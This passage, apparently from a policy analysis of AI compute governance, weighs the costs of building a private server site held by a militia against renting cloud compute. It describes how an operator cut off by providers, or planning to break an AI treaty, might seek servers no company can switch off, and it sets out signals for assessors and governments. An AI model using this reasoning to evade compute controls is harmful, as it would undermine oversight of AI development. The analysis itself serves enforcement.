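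An enclave is at best slightly cheaper than renting, and only for an operator who keeps the servers busy and safe for about three years. Building there would make sense in only two situations.

An operator would have more reason to build a physical site if it could no longer rent computing. Blocking its account at one company would not be enough, because it could go to another. Providers in many countries, including China, would have to apply similar checks and share what they learned about suspicious customers. If even partial restrictions doubled the rent an operator had to pay, buying the B300 server would pay off in less than ten months. Because stricter checks on rented computing would make physical sites more attractive, governments that introduce them should also watch server shipments more closely.

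The other is a need for independence over many years. A group that plans to break an AI treaty, or that expects every provider to ban it eventually, might pay extra for a server that no company can switch off. A militia would control the server instead, so the arrangement makes most sense for the militia itself or someone it has strong reasons to protect. If an assessor finds that an operator bought servers for an enclave when it could have rented cheaper ones, the most likely explanation is that the operator expects to be cut off, and the assessor would next need to find out why.
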